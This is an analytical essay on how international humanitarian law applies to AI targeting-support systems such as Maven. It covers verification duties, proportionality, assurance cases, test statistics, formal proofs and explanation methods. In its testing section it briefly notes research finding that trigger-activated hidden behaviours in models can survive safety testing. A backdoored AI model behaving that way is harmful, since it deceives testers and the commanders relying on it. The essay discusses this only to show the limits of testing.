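Commanders are also responsible for information they could have obtained. In its 1987 commentary on the treaty, the ICRC wrote that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. A report by the Yugoslav tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, cited by legal researcher Natali Gbele in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), says commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and must use the technical means they have to identify targets.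 A commander can't plead a lack of information if a drone is already circling over the warehouse and nobody looks at its pictures.

Nasu (2025) distinguishes between applying the law during operations, through training and supervision, and applying it afterwards, when outsiders judge what happened. The difference matters because a criminal court gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. When a victim's status was doubtful, the Yugoslav tribunal required prosecutors on a charge of attacking civilians to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An officer who aimed only to pass that test would do much less than Article 57 requires, so an acquittal doesn't prove that the checks were adequate.

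### Why lawyers resist a percentage

US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification" of a target, which their instructions defined as "reasonable certainty" that it was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, as a policy stricter than the law. Neither standard includes a numerical threshold. Schmitt and Schauss found that the delegates who drafted the treaty in the 1970s discussed the presumption but did not settle the level of certainty required.

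The usual reason for not setting a numerical threshold of certainty is that the certainty required depends on context. Schmitt and Schauss argue that a commander may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm. They write this relationship as formulas but decline to say at what value an attack becomes lawful. The revised US manual lists similar considerations: the time and resources available, the danger to civilians from a wrong decision, the danger to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

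Corn's *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* proposes graded standards of evidence that draw on American rules for police searches. For enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war, Corn would require only reasonable suspicion. For objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a warehouse, he proposes probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. For civilians believed to have joined the fighting, the evidence should make it more likely than not that they have. American courts do not require probable cause to reach 50 percent, so a score of 92 percent would be ample for a warehouse under Corn's standards. Any problem with acting on such a score probably lies in something other than its size.

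Adil Haque, another legal scholar, offers a better explanation of what might be wrong. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his view on attacks against people, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and it must also be solid enough to support any belief at all. An analyst who has seen one photograph and another who has watched a site for a month might both say "92 percent", but one new picture could easily change the first analyst's mind. The percentage expresses how likely something is, but not how solid the evidence is. US intelligence standards also separate these ideas, using one set of terms for likelihood and another for the analyst's confidence in the judgment.

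Without a number, "reasonable" gives engineers no specific standard to build to, and people can defend almost any level of doubt after a bad strike. An army could reduce this problem by setting numerical minimums for particular tools as policy, while keeping the legal test for the decision as a whole.

### A warehouse with a score of 92 percent

Suppose an AI decision support system rates a warehouse 92 percent likely to be an arms store and gives no reasons. The commander first has to find out what the number means. It could mean that 92 of every 100 buildings with this rating in realistic tests held arms, or it could only measure how closely the warehouse resembles the arms stores in the training data. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report on decision support, describes how a machine-learning program might identify a missile by such a resemblance. A strong resemblance is useful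 evidence, but a 92 percent resemblance does not mean there is a 92 percent chance that the warehouse holds arms.

The commander also needs to know what evidence went into the rating and whether the pieces of evidence are independent. The commander needs to know what the label covers, too, because a police armoury and a licensed gun shop are both "arms stores" in ordinary English, but may not contribute to the enemy's military action. Finally, the commander has to ask who is in the building and how soon someone could check it again.

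A commander could answer most of these questions from the developer's test report, a dated list of the inputs and a drone flight, and none of them requires understanding the model's mathematics. How many answers the commander must have before striking depends on the circumstances.

The time available affects which checks are feasible. If the strike is scheduled for next week, the staff can fly a drone over the yard and send the file to the intelligence agencies for vetting. Ordering the attack on the score alone would then breach the duty to verify, however good the software is, because better checks were available. If men are loading rockets in the yard and will fire them at a town in ten minutes, the law allows a quicker decision, but the commander can see the rockets, so the score hardly matters. The decision is much harder when the urgency comes from the software, for example when it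 predicts that weapons no one can see will leave within ten minutes. The commander then has to rely on one unexplained output for both the target and the reason to hurry.

The age of the images can change the probability that a building is an arms store. Suppose that one arms store in ten turns to civilian use each year and that no civilian warehouse becomes an arms store. If the program gave the building a 92 percent chance of being an arms store based on three-year-old images, the chance that it is one today is 0.92 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 67 percent. If the images were taken yesterday, the chance is still about 92 percent. The screen will show 92 percent in both cases unless the developers adjusted for the images' age.

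The number of people inside affects how sure the commander has to be. The warehouse may be empty at three in the morning and have forty people working in it during the day shift, so the 8 percent chance of a mistake could be a chance of destroying some furniture or of killing forty civilians. Schmitt's reasoning implies that 92 percent certainty could be enough for the empty building and too little for the full one. If the commander can wait until night without losing the target, waiting is a feasible precaution and the law requires it.

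Even if the software is right, the commander must count any civilians inside the warehouse in the proportionality assessment. He must also count the patients in the clinic, because exploding ammunition may cause harm far beyond the reach of the bomb itself. The more certain he is that the warehouse holds explosives, the more harm to the clinic he should expect.

### Whether a score can count as verification

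Lawyers disagree on whether a commander can satisfy the duty to verify a target by relying on a score given without reasons, even if thorough tests showed that 92 out of 100 such scores were correct.

The wording of Article 57 supports those who think a commander can rely on a score that nobody can explain. It requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target but doesn't prescribe what kind of evidence they use. Armies already act on sources they can't explain. A handler will trust a dog with a good record of finding explosives without knowing how it recognises them, and an informant who is usually right may refuse to say how he knows. It would be odd to reject a well-tested score and accept an officer's worse guess merely because the officer can give reasons for it. The ICRC, which is cautious about these systems, agrees that commanders must assess information from all available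 sources and that well-designed tools may help them. On this view, ignoring a good score could itself be a failure of precaution.

The opposing view is that an officer can't verify a target with a system the officer can't question. The ICRC considers that relying on one system's output alone to decide that an object is a military objective is "unlikely to satisfy" the legal obligation. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge the outputs and to check them against another source. Assaad and Dorsey call models that nobody can question about their reasoning "ill-suited for military decision-making". Gbele argues that a commander must assess the system's reliability as well as the target, and that a person's final approval does not replace that assessment.

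The comparison with the dog supports this objection, because the dog is sniffing the actual building and its handler knows roughly what confuses it. A software test record describes the program's average performance, but the commander is about to bomb one particular warehouse. A program that treats walled yards as military may be right 92 times in 100 overall and wrong about nearly every builder's yard. An officer who knew that the wall had raised the score could allow for that. Without the list of inputs, the officer also can't tell whether a report that seems to confirm the result is independent or was already one of those inputs.

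The ICRC warns against relying on a single output, whether or not it comes with an explanation. Even a well-explained score would be insufficient if a drone could have checked the yard and nobody sent it. If fresh, independent evidence supported the score, it might be acceptable without an explanation. A score without reasons can therefore still be evidence, but it makes the other checks more necessary because the commander can't see whether the program handles this building badly.

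A tested score can probably be part of verification, but it is rarely enough on its own. It might be enough when no other check is possible in time, delay would lead to deaths, and the developers have tested the program on similar buildings in similar conditions. A warehouse that has been on a planned target list for weeks doesn't meet these conditions, because there has been time for other checks.

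### Why proportionality is harder to delegate

Inspectors could open the warehouse and see whether it holds weapons, so developers can compare a program's ratings with what was really there. No inspection could establish whether twelve civilian deaths were excessive for the destruction of 200 rockets. There is no common unit for the two, and reasonable commanders may disagree. Articles of War's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who wrote that weighing military advantage "is not an exact science" and called it a "subjective evaluation".

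The military advantage of a strike also depends on plans that the commander may not have shared with anyone. Destroying 200 rockets is worth much more the night before an enemy offensive than the night before a ceasefire. Developers could train a program on thousands of past strikes to predict which ones commanders would approve. The program would reproduce the commanders' habits, including any habit of accepting too many civilian deaths, and the developers would have no correct answers to test it against.

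Software can still supply parts of the assessment, such as estimates of how many people are in the building at noon, how far the blast will reach and how likely the ammunition is to explode. People can check these estimates against what happens. Better estimates may well improve a commander's decision, but the commander still has to decide what harm would be excessive.

Proportionality requires more judgment than identification, but both require some. The ICRC insists that people must make the legal determinations of whether an object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm is excessive. Even when identifying an arms store as a target, the attacker has to decide whether destroying it offers a "definite" advantage. But identifying an arms store is mostly a matter of establishing facts, whereas most of the difficulty in proportionality remains after the facts are known.

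American commands have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior commander. It was never a legal limit, but staff could easily come to treat it as the number of deaths allowed. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. Software could bring the problem back by displaying its estimate of civilian deaths beside such a threshold. An officer who sees "expected 9, threshold 10" may not ask whether nine deaths are too many for this particular store.

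## What high assurance means and how much testing can show

A commander who sees a score of 92 percent needs to know how often such scores are wrong. Engineers would like to answer with high assurance, which means justified, documented confidence that a system's dangerous failures are rarer than a stated limit under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that the program flags fewer than one civilian building in 20,000 as military in daylight satellite images of towns in one region, taken within the past week. Unlike "the program is very accurate," this claim states a limit and conditions, but the developer would still need good evidence for it.

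The developer also has to say which failure is dangerous, since this depends on what the program does. For a program that proposes targets, it is flagging a civilian building, while for one that checks target lists, it is missing a school. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs.

Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptable for a defined use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a similar "assurance package", a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its purpose. Under the guidebook, a model is trustworthy if it dependably does its job and avoids undesirable behaviour, and if the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The condition about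 people is easy to forget, but a classifier that works well on week-old images isn't safe if headquarters staff feed it images from 2019.

### Why aviation's limits rest on more than testing

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical limits on failure. US and European regulators want any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. For failures that might kill or seriously injure a few people on board, the limit is about one in ten million.

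Nobody could fly long enough to show that an aircraft meets the stricter limit. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, and a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would take 274 years. Manufacturers therefore measure how often individual parts fail, which happens often enough to count, and use those rates to calculate the risk to the whole aircraft. If a hydraulic pump fails once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft has three pumps on separate circuits, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Regulators also reject designs in which any single failure could bring the aircraft down, and they check the calculations against maintenance records and crash investigations.

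The multiplication works only if the pumps fail independently. One batch of contaminated fluid could stop all three. The problem is worse for software, because three computers running the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. Aviation regulators therefore expect stricter development methods for software that could do more harm, instead of asking for a failure rate. For the most critical software, developers trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, test each decision in the code, and have someone other than the programmer check much of the work.

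Developers of targeting AI can copy the form of this argument but little of its evidence. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so it contains no line of code that a reviewer could trace to the requirement "do not confuse a builder's yard with a barracks". Its errors on similar buildings are also not independent. Airliner crashes are obvious to everyone, so aviation also gets much better feedback on its failures.

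### An assurance case for a building classifier

Suppose a developer offers a program that marks buildings in satellite images as probable military storage. The developer claims that it wrongly flags fewer than one civilian building in 20,000. Analysts may use a flag as a reason to look at a building, but a flag alone can't put the building on a target list. The claim covers one region, one type of satellite, images less than a week old and one version of the software. A short assurance case might look like this:

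| What has to be true | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The program rarely flags civilian buildings | Results on buildings whose use inspectors or local records have confirmed | Few builders' yards or police depots in the sample |
| The test buildings resemble those in the war | Comparison of region, season, camera angle and building type | No images of bombed districts |
| Enemy deception rarely changes the label | Trials with dummy launchers, nets and altered images | Covers only the tricks the testers thought of |
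| Staff stay within the conditions of use | A software block on old images, and exercises with real staff | Nobody has watched staff use it at wartime speed |
| The claim still holds after deployment | Checks on incoming images, and new tests after each update | Nobody knows the true use of most flagged buildings |

The right-hand column is the most useful to a commander because it shows where not to rely on the program. If nobody has tested the program on images of bombed districts, the developer can collect some or exclude those districts from the conditions of use. The argument also applies only to the purpose it was made for. Evidence that supports using the flags as hints for analysts would be far too weak to support sending them straight to a strike planner.

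An assurance case can mislead because the team that writes it usually wants approval and tends to look for supporting evidence. An independent reviewer should therefore look for flaws in the argument, and should have access to the test data and the authority to refuse approval.

### Why a low error rate can produce mostly wrong flags

A program that wrongly flags only 1 percent of civilian buildings will still make many errors if there are many such buildings, so the developer's limit of one in 20,000 may not be excessive.

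In a hypothetical city of 100,000 buildings, 500 are military. The program finds 95 percent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Civilian | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged buildings that are military, is 475 divided by 1,470, or 32 percent. About two of every three flagged buildings are civilian. The program rarely flags a civilian building, but civilian buildings outnumber military ones by 199 to 1, so these rare errors still outnumber the correct flags.

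The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. The program here scores 99 percent, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.5 percent. Recall is the share of military buildings that the program finds, here 95 percent. Precision is the manual's name for positive predictive value. A company could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy and 95 percent recall for a program whose flags are mostly wrong, so an officer should ask for the precision. The officer should also ask what share of the buildings in the test were military, because precision will be much higher on a test set that is half military than in a real city.

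For 99 percent of the flags to be right, there could be only about 4.8 wrong flags alongside the 475 correct ones. Dividing 4.8 by 99,500 gives a false-flag rate of about 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000, which is roughly 200 times lower than 1 percent.

An army can also raise the predictive value by searching less widely. Suppose other intelligence has already narrowed the search to 1,000 buildings, half of them military. With the same error rates, the program flags 475 military buildings and five civilian ones, so 99 percent of its flags are right. In practice the result would be worse, because the 500 civilian buildings came under suspicion by looking or behaving like military ones. If the program wrongly flags 10 percent of them, it flags 50 instead of five, and the predictive value falls to about 90 percent. That is still far better than the result of searching the whole city, which is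 a good reason to use such programs late in target development.

An independent second source helps as much. If analysts check the 1,470 flagged buildings against intercepted signals, with the same error rates as the program, about 451 military and ten civilian buildings remain, and 98 percent of the remaining flags are correct. But a second program that uses the same photographs may misclassify the same walled yards, so most of the 995 false flags could remain, just as the same bad fluid could make all three pumps fail.

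### How many test cases a claim requires

Testers can calculate how much evidence they need to support a claim of a low error rate. Suppose a program has a true error rate of *p*, and testers try it on *n* independent cases. The chance that it gets every case right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does, testers by convention rule out any error rate that would have made a perfect result less than 5 percent likely. To find the highest rate they can't rule out, they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small error rates ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The highest remaining rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

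To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 correctly labelled cases without a single failure. One in 1,000 is an upper limit, and the true rate could be anywhere below it. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or worse, a test of 3,000 cases would produce no failures at most 5 percent of the time.

To support the claim of one in 20,000 for the building classifier, testers would need to run it on 60,000 confirmed civilian buildings without a single false flag. If it made one mistake, the limit would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need roughly 95,000 buildings. *Point, click, destroy*, a 2026 review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, says that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Testing this one would take at least six times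 as many, all different from the training images.

Disproving a claim takes much less testing than supporting it. If a program is wrong once in 20 cases, testing it on 60 cases has about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one error. A few days of testing can therefore be enough to reject a bad program, even though months may not be enough to show that a good one is safe.

#### The strikes on Iran as a test

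Heavy use in war might supply the missing test cases. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. The Reuters article he links for the figure is dated 20 March, before the 38-day campaign ended, so it can't be the source for the full total. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, give 13,000 from Pentagon data, but the difference hardly affects the calculation.

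Suppose investigators had checked all 13,500 strikes and found that every target was what its folder described. The upper limit on the error rate would still be 3/13,500, or one in 4,500. At that rate, another campaign of the same size would include three wrong targets on average.

No such check is public, and a preliminary inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible for hitting the school in Minab. If the school were the only mistake, the limit would be about one in 2,800, but establishing that would require checking the other 13,499 strikes. A more realistic inquiry might examine 300 strikes chosen at random. If it found no mistakes, the limit would be 1 percent, which would still allow for 135 wrong targets in the campaign.

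The strikes would be poor test cases even with full investigations. Fifty bombs on one missile base are closer to one test than to 50, because if the base is real, all 50 targets are correct. The outcomes also reflect the work of analysts, vetting agencies and lawyers. A good record would be evidence that the whole process worked on those targets, but only weak evidence of how the software performs when it proposes a new building as a target.

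How strict the limit on the error rate must be also depends on the number of targets. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. These figures are for capacity, and the number of strikes was much lower. At one error in 1,000, running at full capacity would have produced one wrong target a day before the change and five after it. Keeping it at one a day would require an error rate of one in 5,000, and showing this would take 15,000 test cases without an error instead of 3,000.

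### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three depends on assumptions that are all doubtful in war: that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the program will handle, that the testers know the right answers, and that the program stays the same.

#### Unrepresentative cases

*Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines because people there stood against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms made errors because of snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. No amount of further testing in Afghanistan would have revealed these problems.

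A large test can also include too few cases of one kind to show much about them. If a program passes 3,000 cases and only 30 of them show jungle, the limit of one in 1,000 applies to the whole mixture. For jungle alone, the limit is 3/30, or 10 percent. The test sets no limit for kinds of scenes it doesn't include.

Engineers usually interpolate between test points. If an aircraft handles well at 500 and 600 kilometres an hour, it will almost certainly handle well at 550. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine-learning models often don't behave so smoothly. A tiny change in the input can reverse the output, and such failures can occur anywhere in the range of normal use. Aircraft designers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound, but testers have no theory that predicts where a neural network will fail. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average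 and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers use the result of each trial to choose a harder one.

#### Deception

The calculation puts an upper limit on the failure rate for randomly chosen inputs, but an enemy can choose inputs that make the program fail. A paint pattern that confuses the program might occur naturally on one roof in ten million. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovered it could paint it on many roofs within a week. The ICRC adds that opponents will deliberately act unpredictably, which can quickly make training data obsolete.

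Tampering with the model is even harder to detect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden behaviours can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke them. If a particular word in a report triggers the behaviour and none of the 3,000 test reports contains that word, the test cannot show how the model will behave when the word appears.

#### Missing ground truth

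Testers can check whether an image shows a truck, but they can rarely inspect a suspected drone workshop in enemy territory. They may use buildings at home instead, which brings back the problem of unrepresentative cases. Or they may use earlier analysts' judgments as the correct answers, but then the test measures agreement with those analysts, even where they were wrong. If one label in 500 is wrong, a test can't establish an error rate of one in 1,000, because the wrong labels would outnumber the system's errors.

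The guidebook describes a partial remedy called metamorphic testing. Testers who don't know the right answer may still know how a change to the input should affect it. For instance, if a program labels a building in a satellite image as a furniture store, rotating the image shouldn't change the label to arms store. If the label changes, the program has a fault, but a program can also pass the test by giving the same wrong label both times.

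#### Software updates

A test result applies only to the version tested. Retraining a model changes its performance, and according to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers generally can't predict by how much. Yet Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release. To show in those 30 days that a new version's error rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need 100 new, correctly labelled cases every day. Reusing old cases saves work, but developers who have seen them can tune the program to pass.

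Refusing updates isn't safe either, because it leaves known faults in place. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, recommends introducing new decision-support tools in command centres during real operations so that users can report problems to the programmers. The paper's two case studies concern ammunition supply and air mission planning, where staff can often notice a bad suggestion before it does much damage. This method is much harder to defend for a program that proposes buildings to attack.

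Performance can also decline without an update because of changes in the world, which engineers call drift. Testers can detect some drift, such as the arrival of snow, by comparing recent images with the test images. But someone has to check the labels to learn whether they have become worse.

### What mathematical proof can add

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a stated property in every case within a defined range. The Pentagon's guidebook says that, where such methods apply, they give more confidence than testing does. It also says they supplement physical tests rather than replace them.

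For an image classifier, the verifier might start with a photograph of a furniture warehouse that the program correctly labels as civilian, then define a set of all images in which each pixel's brightness differs from the original by at most 2 percent. A test could try a million of these images. Verification software instead turns the network into a large set of equations and inequalities and searches for any image in the set that the network would label "arms store". If the software proves that there is none, the label is safe against every change of that kind.

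Proving anything broad about a large model remains hard, though tools have improved since the guidebook's example, Neurify, verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. The guidebook describes language models as orders of magnitude larger. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them, and many AI models use low-precision numbers to save time. Small errors can build up until the program on the computer behaves differently from the one in the proof.

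The greater difficulty for targeting is stating what to prove. "Brightness changes by at most 2 percent" is easy to write as mathematics, but nobody can write "this building makes an effective contribution to military action" as a condition on pixels. The proof therefore shows that a label stays the same when the image changes slightly, not that the label is correct. If the program had labelled the furniture warehouse an arms store, a verifier might prove with equal rigour that it would keep making that mistake. The result would also cover only slight variations of one photograph, not photographs of other buildings.

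Proof may be more valuable for the ordinary software around the model. A developer could prove that the platform never forwards a proposed target within 200 metres of a site on the no-strike list without a second approval, and that it always rejects images older than a set limit. These guarantees would hold however badly the neural network performed, but they would depend on accurate data. If a clinic is missing from the no-strike list, the software could meet its specification and still forward a target next to the clinic without a second approval.

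### Maven's published accuracy figures

The public figures for Maven's accuracy are old and incomplete. Press reports in 2024 said that it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the XVIII Airborne Corps. They also said that its training data came mainly from deserts and that it did worse elsewhere. The drop from 70 to 30 percent between Afghanistan and the Philippines also comes from earlier models. Developers have revised the models since, so these figures don't show how well the 2026 software worked in Iran. No comparable figure for the newer models appears to be public.

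Even when they were current, the figures left out the false-flag rate, which matters most for civilians. If "60 percent" means that the program found 60 percent of the military objects, it could describe a dangerous program or a very cautious one, depending on that rate. In the invented city, such a program would find 300 of the 500 military buildings. With a false-flag rate of 1 percent, only 23 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 97 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent.

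The human analysts recognised objects better than the program, but they couldn't have looked at nearly as many images. A program that finds 60 percent of the launchers in a million images may be more useful to an army than analysts who find 84 percent of the launchers in the few thousand images they have time for. But unless its false-flag rate is much lower, the larger search will also wrongly label more yards and endanger more of the people living near them.

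Figures for language models are no better a guide. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now out of date, and answering general questions is a different task from summarising a target folder. The benchmark does support Kane and Chaudhry's point that reliability varies greatly between tasks, which is a reason to test a model on targeting documents before using it for them.

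### How the Pentagon tests AI now

The Pentagon's written methods account for many of these difficulties. Its developmental testers follow the 2025 guidebook and work with engineers while a system is being built. Operational testers then judge whether troops can use the system in realistic conditions, following the rules in the 2024 manual.

The manual's best safeguard is a separate set of test data that developers never see, so they can't tune a program to pass the test. The set must contain no examples from the training data, must include unfamiliar and faulty inputs, and should grow over time. Testers must also check how closely their data match the real environment and try to corrupt or deceive the system. After deployment, they must watch for drift and keep a way to return to an earlier version if problems appear. They must also test the people and the software together, including whether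 users notice when the system behaves unexpectedly.

The manual sets no general limit on wrong targets, so Maven could follow every procedure without showing that its error rate is below any particular level. The manual also doesn't apply to generative AI, including Maven's language models. The Department of Defense promised to extend it when test methods for such systems mature. In February 2025, the department's guidebook described those methods as still in their "infancy" and added that the armed services had not yet published procedures for formally accepting machine-learning models of any kind.

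In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* to Congress (March 2026), the Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, states that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and that simulation has to fill part of the gap. Simulation can supply thousands of cases because it makes rare and dangerous situations easy to repeat. But a neural network may respond to details that the simulation leaves out and that no person would notice, such as the noise of a particular camera. The office therefore wants to keep checking simulations against physical tests. The report has no entry for Maven in its lists of department-wide and Army programmes, so it gives the public no independent assessment of the platform.

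Hegseth halved DOT&E's staff, according to Tom's Hardware. The office plans to rewrite its manuals and combine tests by contractors, developers and operational testers. Combining the tests would reveal faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has likewise urged the Pentagon to involve testers sooner and to test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations. Earlier testing suits software that changes every few weeks, provided that someone still withholds a set of test cases from the developers.

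The push for speed could undo some of these safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board, created in January 2026, that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. The defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, which a Pentagon team still has to complete, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Kane and Chaudhry object to rushed testing partly because they support faster adoption. They expect soldiers to stop trusting a model, and then to bypass it, if nobody has established how it fails.

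## What an explanation of a targeting recommendation must do

Tests can show how often a program is wrong, but a commander also wants to know whether it is wrong about a particular warehouse. Knowing which factors produced the warehouse's score might help. If trucks in the yard at midnight raised the score, an officer can ask why a furniture warehouse would take deliveries at that hour. But if the displayed reason isn't what produced the score, the officer will check the wrong thing and may become more confident.

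Transparency, interpretability, explanation and understanding are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is access to facts about a system, such as its code, training data and test results. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the way the model itself turns inputs into an output. An explanation is an account of an output for a particular person. Understanding is what that person gains if the account works, such as being able to predict when the system will fail. If a developer handed over all of a neural network's billion internal numbers, the network would be transparent without being interpretable. Usage varies, and *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI from the Canadian think tank CIGI, uses transparency as the umbrella term for the other three.

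Governments have found it easier to promise transparency than explanation. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), by Scott Sullivan of West Point, traces the shift from explanation to transparency. NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle. The American-led political declaration of November 2023 calls only for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An army could fully meet that standard without knowing why its program flagged a particular target.

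Sullivan also describes three causes of opacity: secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how neural networks work and how people think. Armies can deal with secrecy by giving the right people clearances, and can overcome much of the lack of knowledge by training users. He considers the mismatch the hardest problem because no amount of mathematical knowledge makes a neural network intelligible.

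An explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. A plausible explanation may give a good reason that the system did not use. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a list of requirements for software that explains itself, treats correctness separately from understandability, timing and scope. An officer who has four minutes to decide cannot use a nine-page explanation, even if it is correct.

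### What each user needs

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) sort explanations by source, depth and scope, and argue that different applications need different kinds. The people who handle a single target folder also need different kinds of explanation from one another.

The analyst needs to know which evidence the program used, in enough detail to open it, such as the number and date of an intercept rather than just "signals intelligence". The commander has less time but needs a broader explanation of why the program chose this warehouse over the similar one next door, and what evidence there is against that choice. A list of supporting evidence isn't enough, since nearly any large building near a front line has something suspicious about it.

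Testers want to know under what conditions the program fails, so they need explanations for thousands of cases that they can sort and compare. If a wall around a warehouse yard turns out to be a leading reason in most of the cases the program wrongly flags, they can report that fault to the developers.

After a strike, an investigator has to establish what happened, including which version of the software ran, what data it had and what the officer saw on the screen. A new explanation from the current version can't be relied on, because the model may have changed since. The investigator therefore depends on what the platform saved at the time.

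### Explaining one flagged warehouse

Suppose an image-recognition program finds trucks in the yard, and a ranking program combines that finding with other records and gives the building a 92 percent chance of being a drone workshop. Developers have at least six ways to explain such a result.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a label. The software can make one by covering a small patch of the image with grey, recording how far the label's score drops, and repeating this across the whole image. If the score for "truck" collapses when the patch covers a vehicle, the analyst knows that the program used the right part of the image. But the map doesn't show how the program interpreted that part. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who showed two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking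 the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps looked almost the same, so an analyst who saw only a bright patch over the dog's face would have found either label convincing.

Feature weights suit the ranking program better, because its inputs are records that have names. In the simplest kind of model, each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to a running total *x*, and the program turns the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The warehouse's score might build up like this:

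| Evidence | Adds to the total | Total so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any large building in the district | −3.0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Trucks arriving at night | +1.6 | −1.4 | 20% |
| Walled yard | +1.3 | −0.1 | 48% |
| A phone that once visited a drone unit | +2.5 | +2.4 | 92% |

The phone seems to add 44 percentage points, raising the probability from 48 to 92 percent. Had it come first in the table, it would have added only 33 points, raising the probability from 5 to 38 percent. The usual remedy, called Shapley values in game theory, is to average each item's gain over every possible order. Over the six orders here, the averages are 44 points for the phone, 24 for the trucks and 19 for the wall, which add up to the full rise of 87. A neural network has no simple table like this, so software has to estimate the contributions by hiding inputs and measuring how the score changes.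 Hiding inputs can produce combinations of evidence that never occur in reality, and the network's response to them may mean little.

Even exact weights describe only how the program used its evidence. They can show that a phone linked to a drone unit mattered most to a recommendation, but the phone may belong to a delivery driver who once brought furniture to the unit's barracks. If the same driver also makes the night deliveries that the program counted as further evidence, the program has treated one man's activity as two independent signs.

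A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. Without the phone record, the score would have been 48 percent. If the program flags only buildings that score above 80 percent, the commander learns that the recommendation depends on one phone record and can send someone to check it. This is probably the most convenient form of explanation for a busy officer, but it is easy to abuse. Without the trucks the score would have been 69 percent, and without the wall 75 percent, so removing any one of the three would have kept the building off the list. A screen that shows only the effect of removing the wall would be accurate but would omit the phone record, which most needs checking.

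The program could instead show similar past cases, such as five buildings with walled yards and night traffic that turned out to be workshops. People find examples persuasive, but these five could mislead. If 60 furniture depots looked just as similar, the estimated chance that the building is a workshop would be 5 in 65, or about 8 percent. The commander should therefore see the closest cases whatever their outcome. The recorded outcomes also need checking, because if staff recorded an earlier mistaken strike as a success, the software will present it as a precedent.

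A provenance list records where each piece of evidence came from, how old it is and who last checked it. The list for a warehouse might show a satellite photograph from yesterday, a phone record from 14 months ago and a database entry that nobody has reviewed since 2019. It doesn't explain how the program combined them, but an analyst can check every line without trusting the program. The main danger is that sources may look independent when they aren't, as when ten reports all repeat one informant. Dates can also mislead, because the date on a record may be the day someone copied it rather than the day someone saw the building. The list should separate the sources that affected the score from those the program only retrieved.

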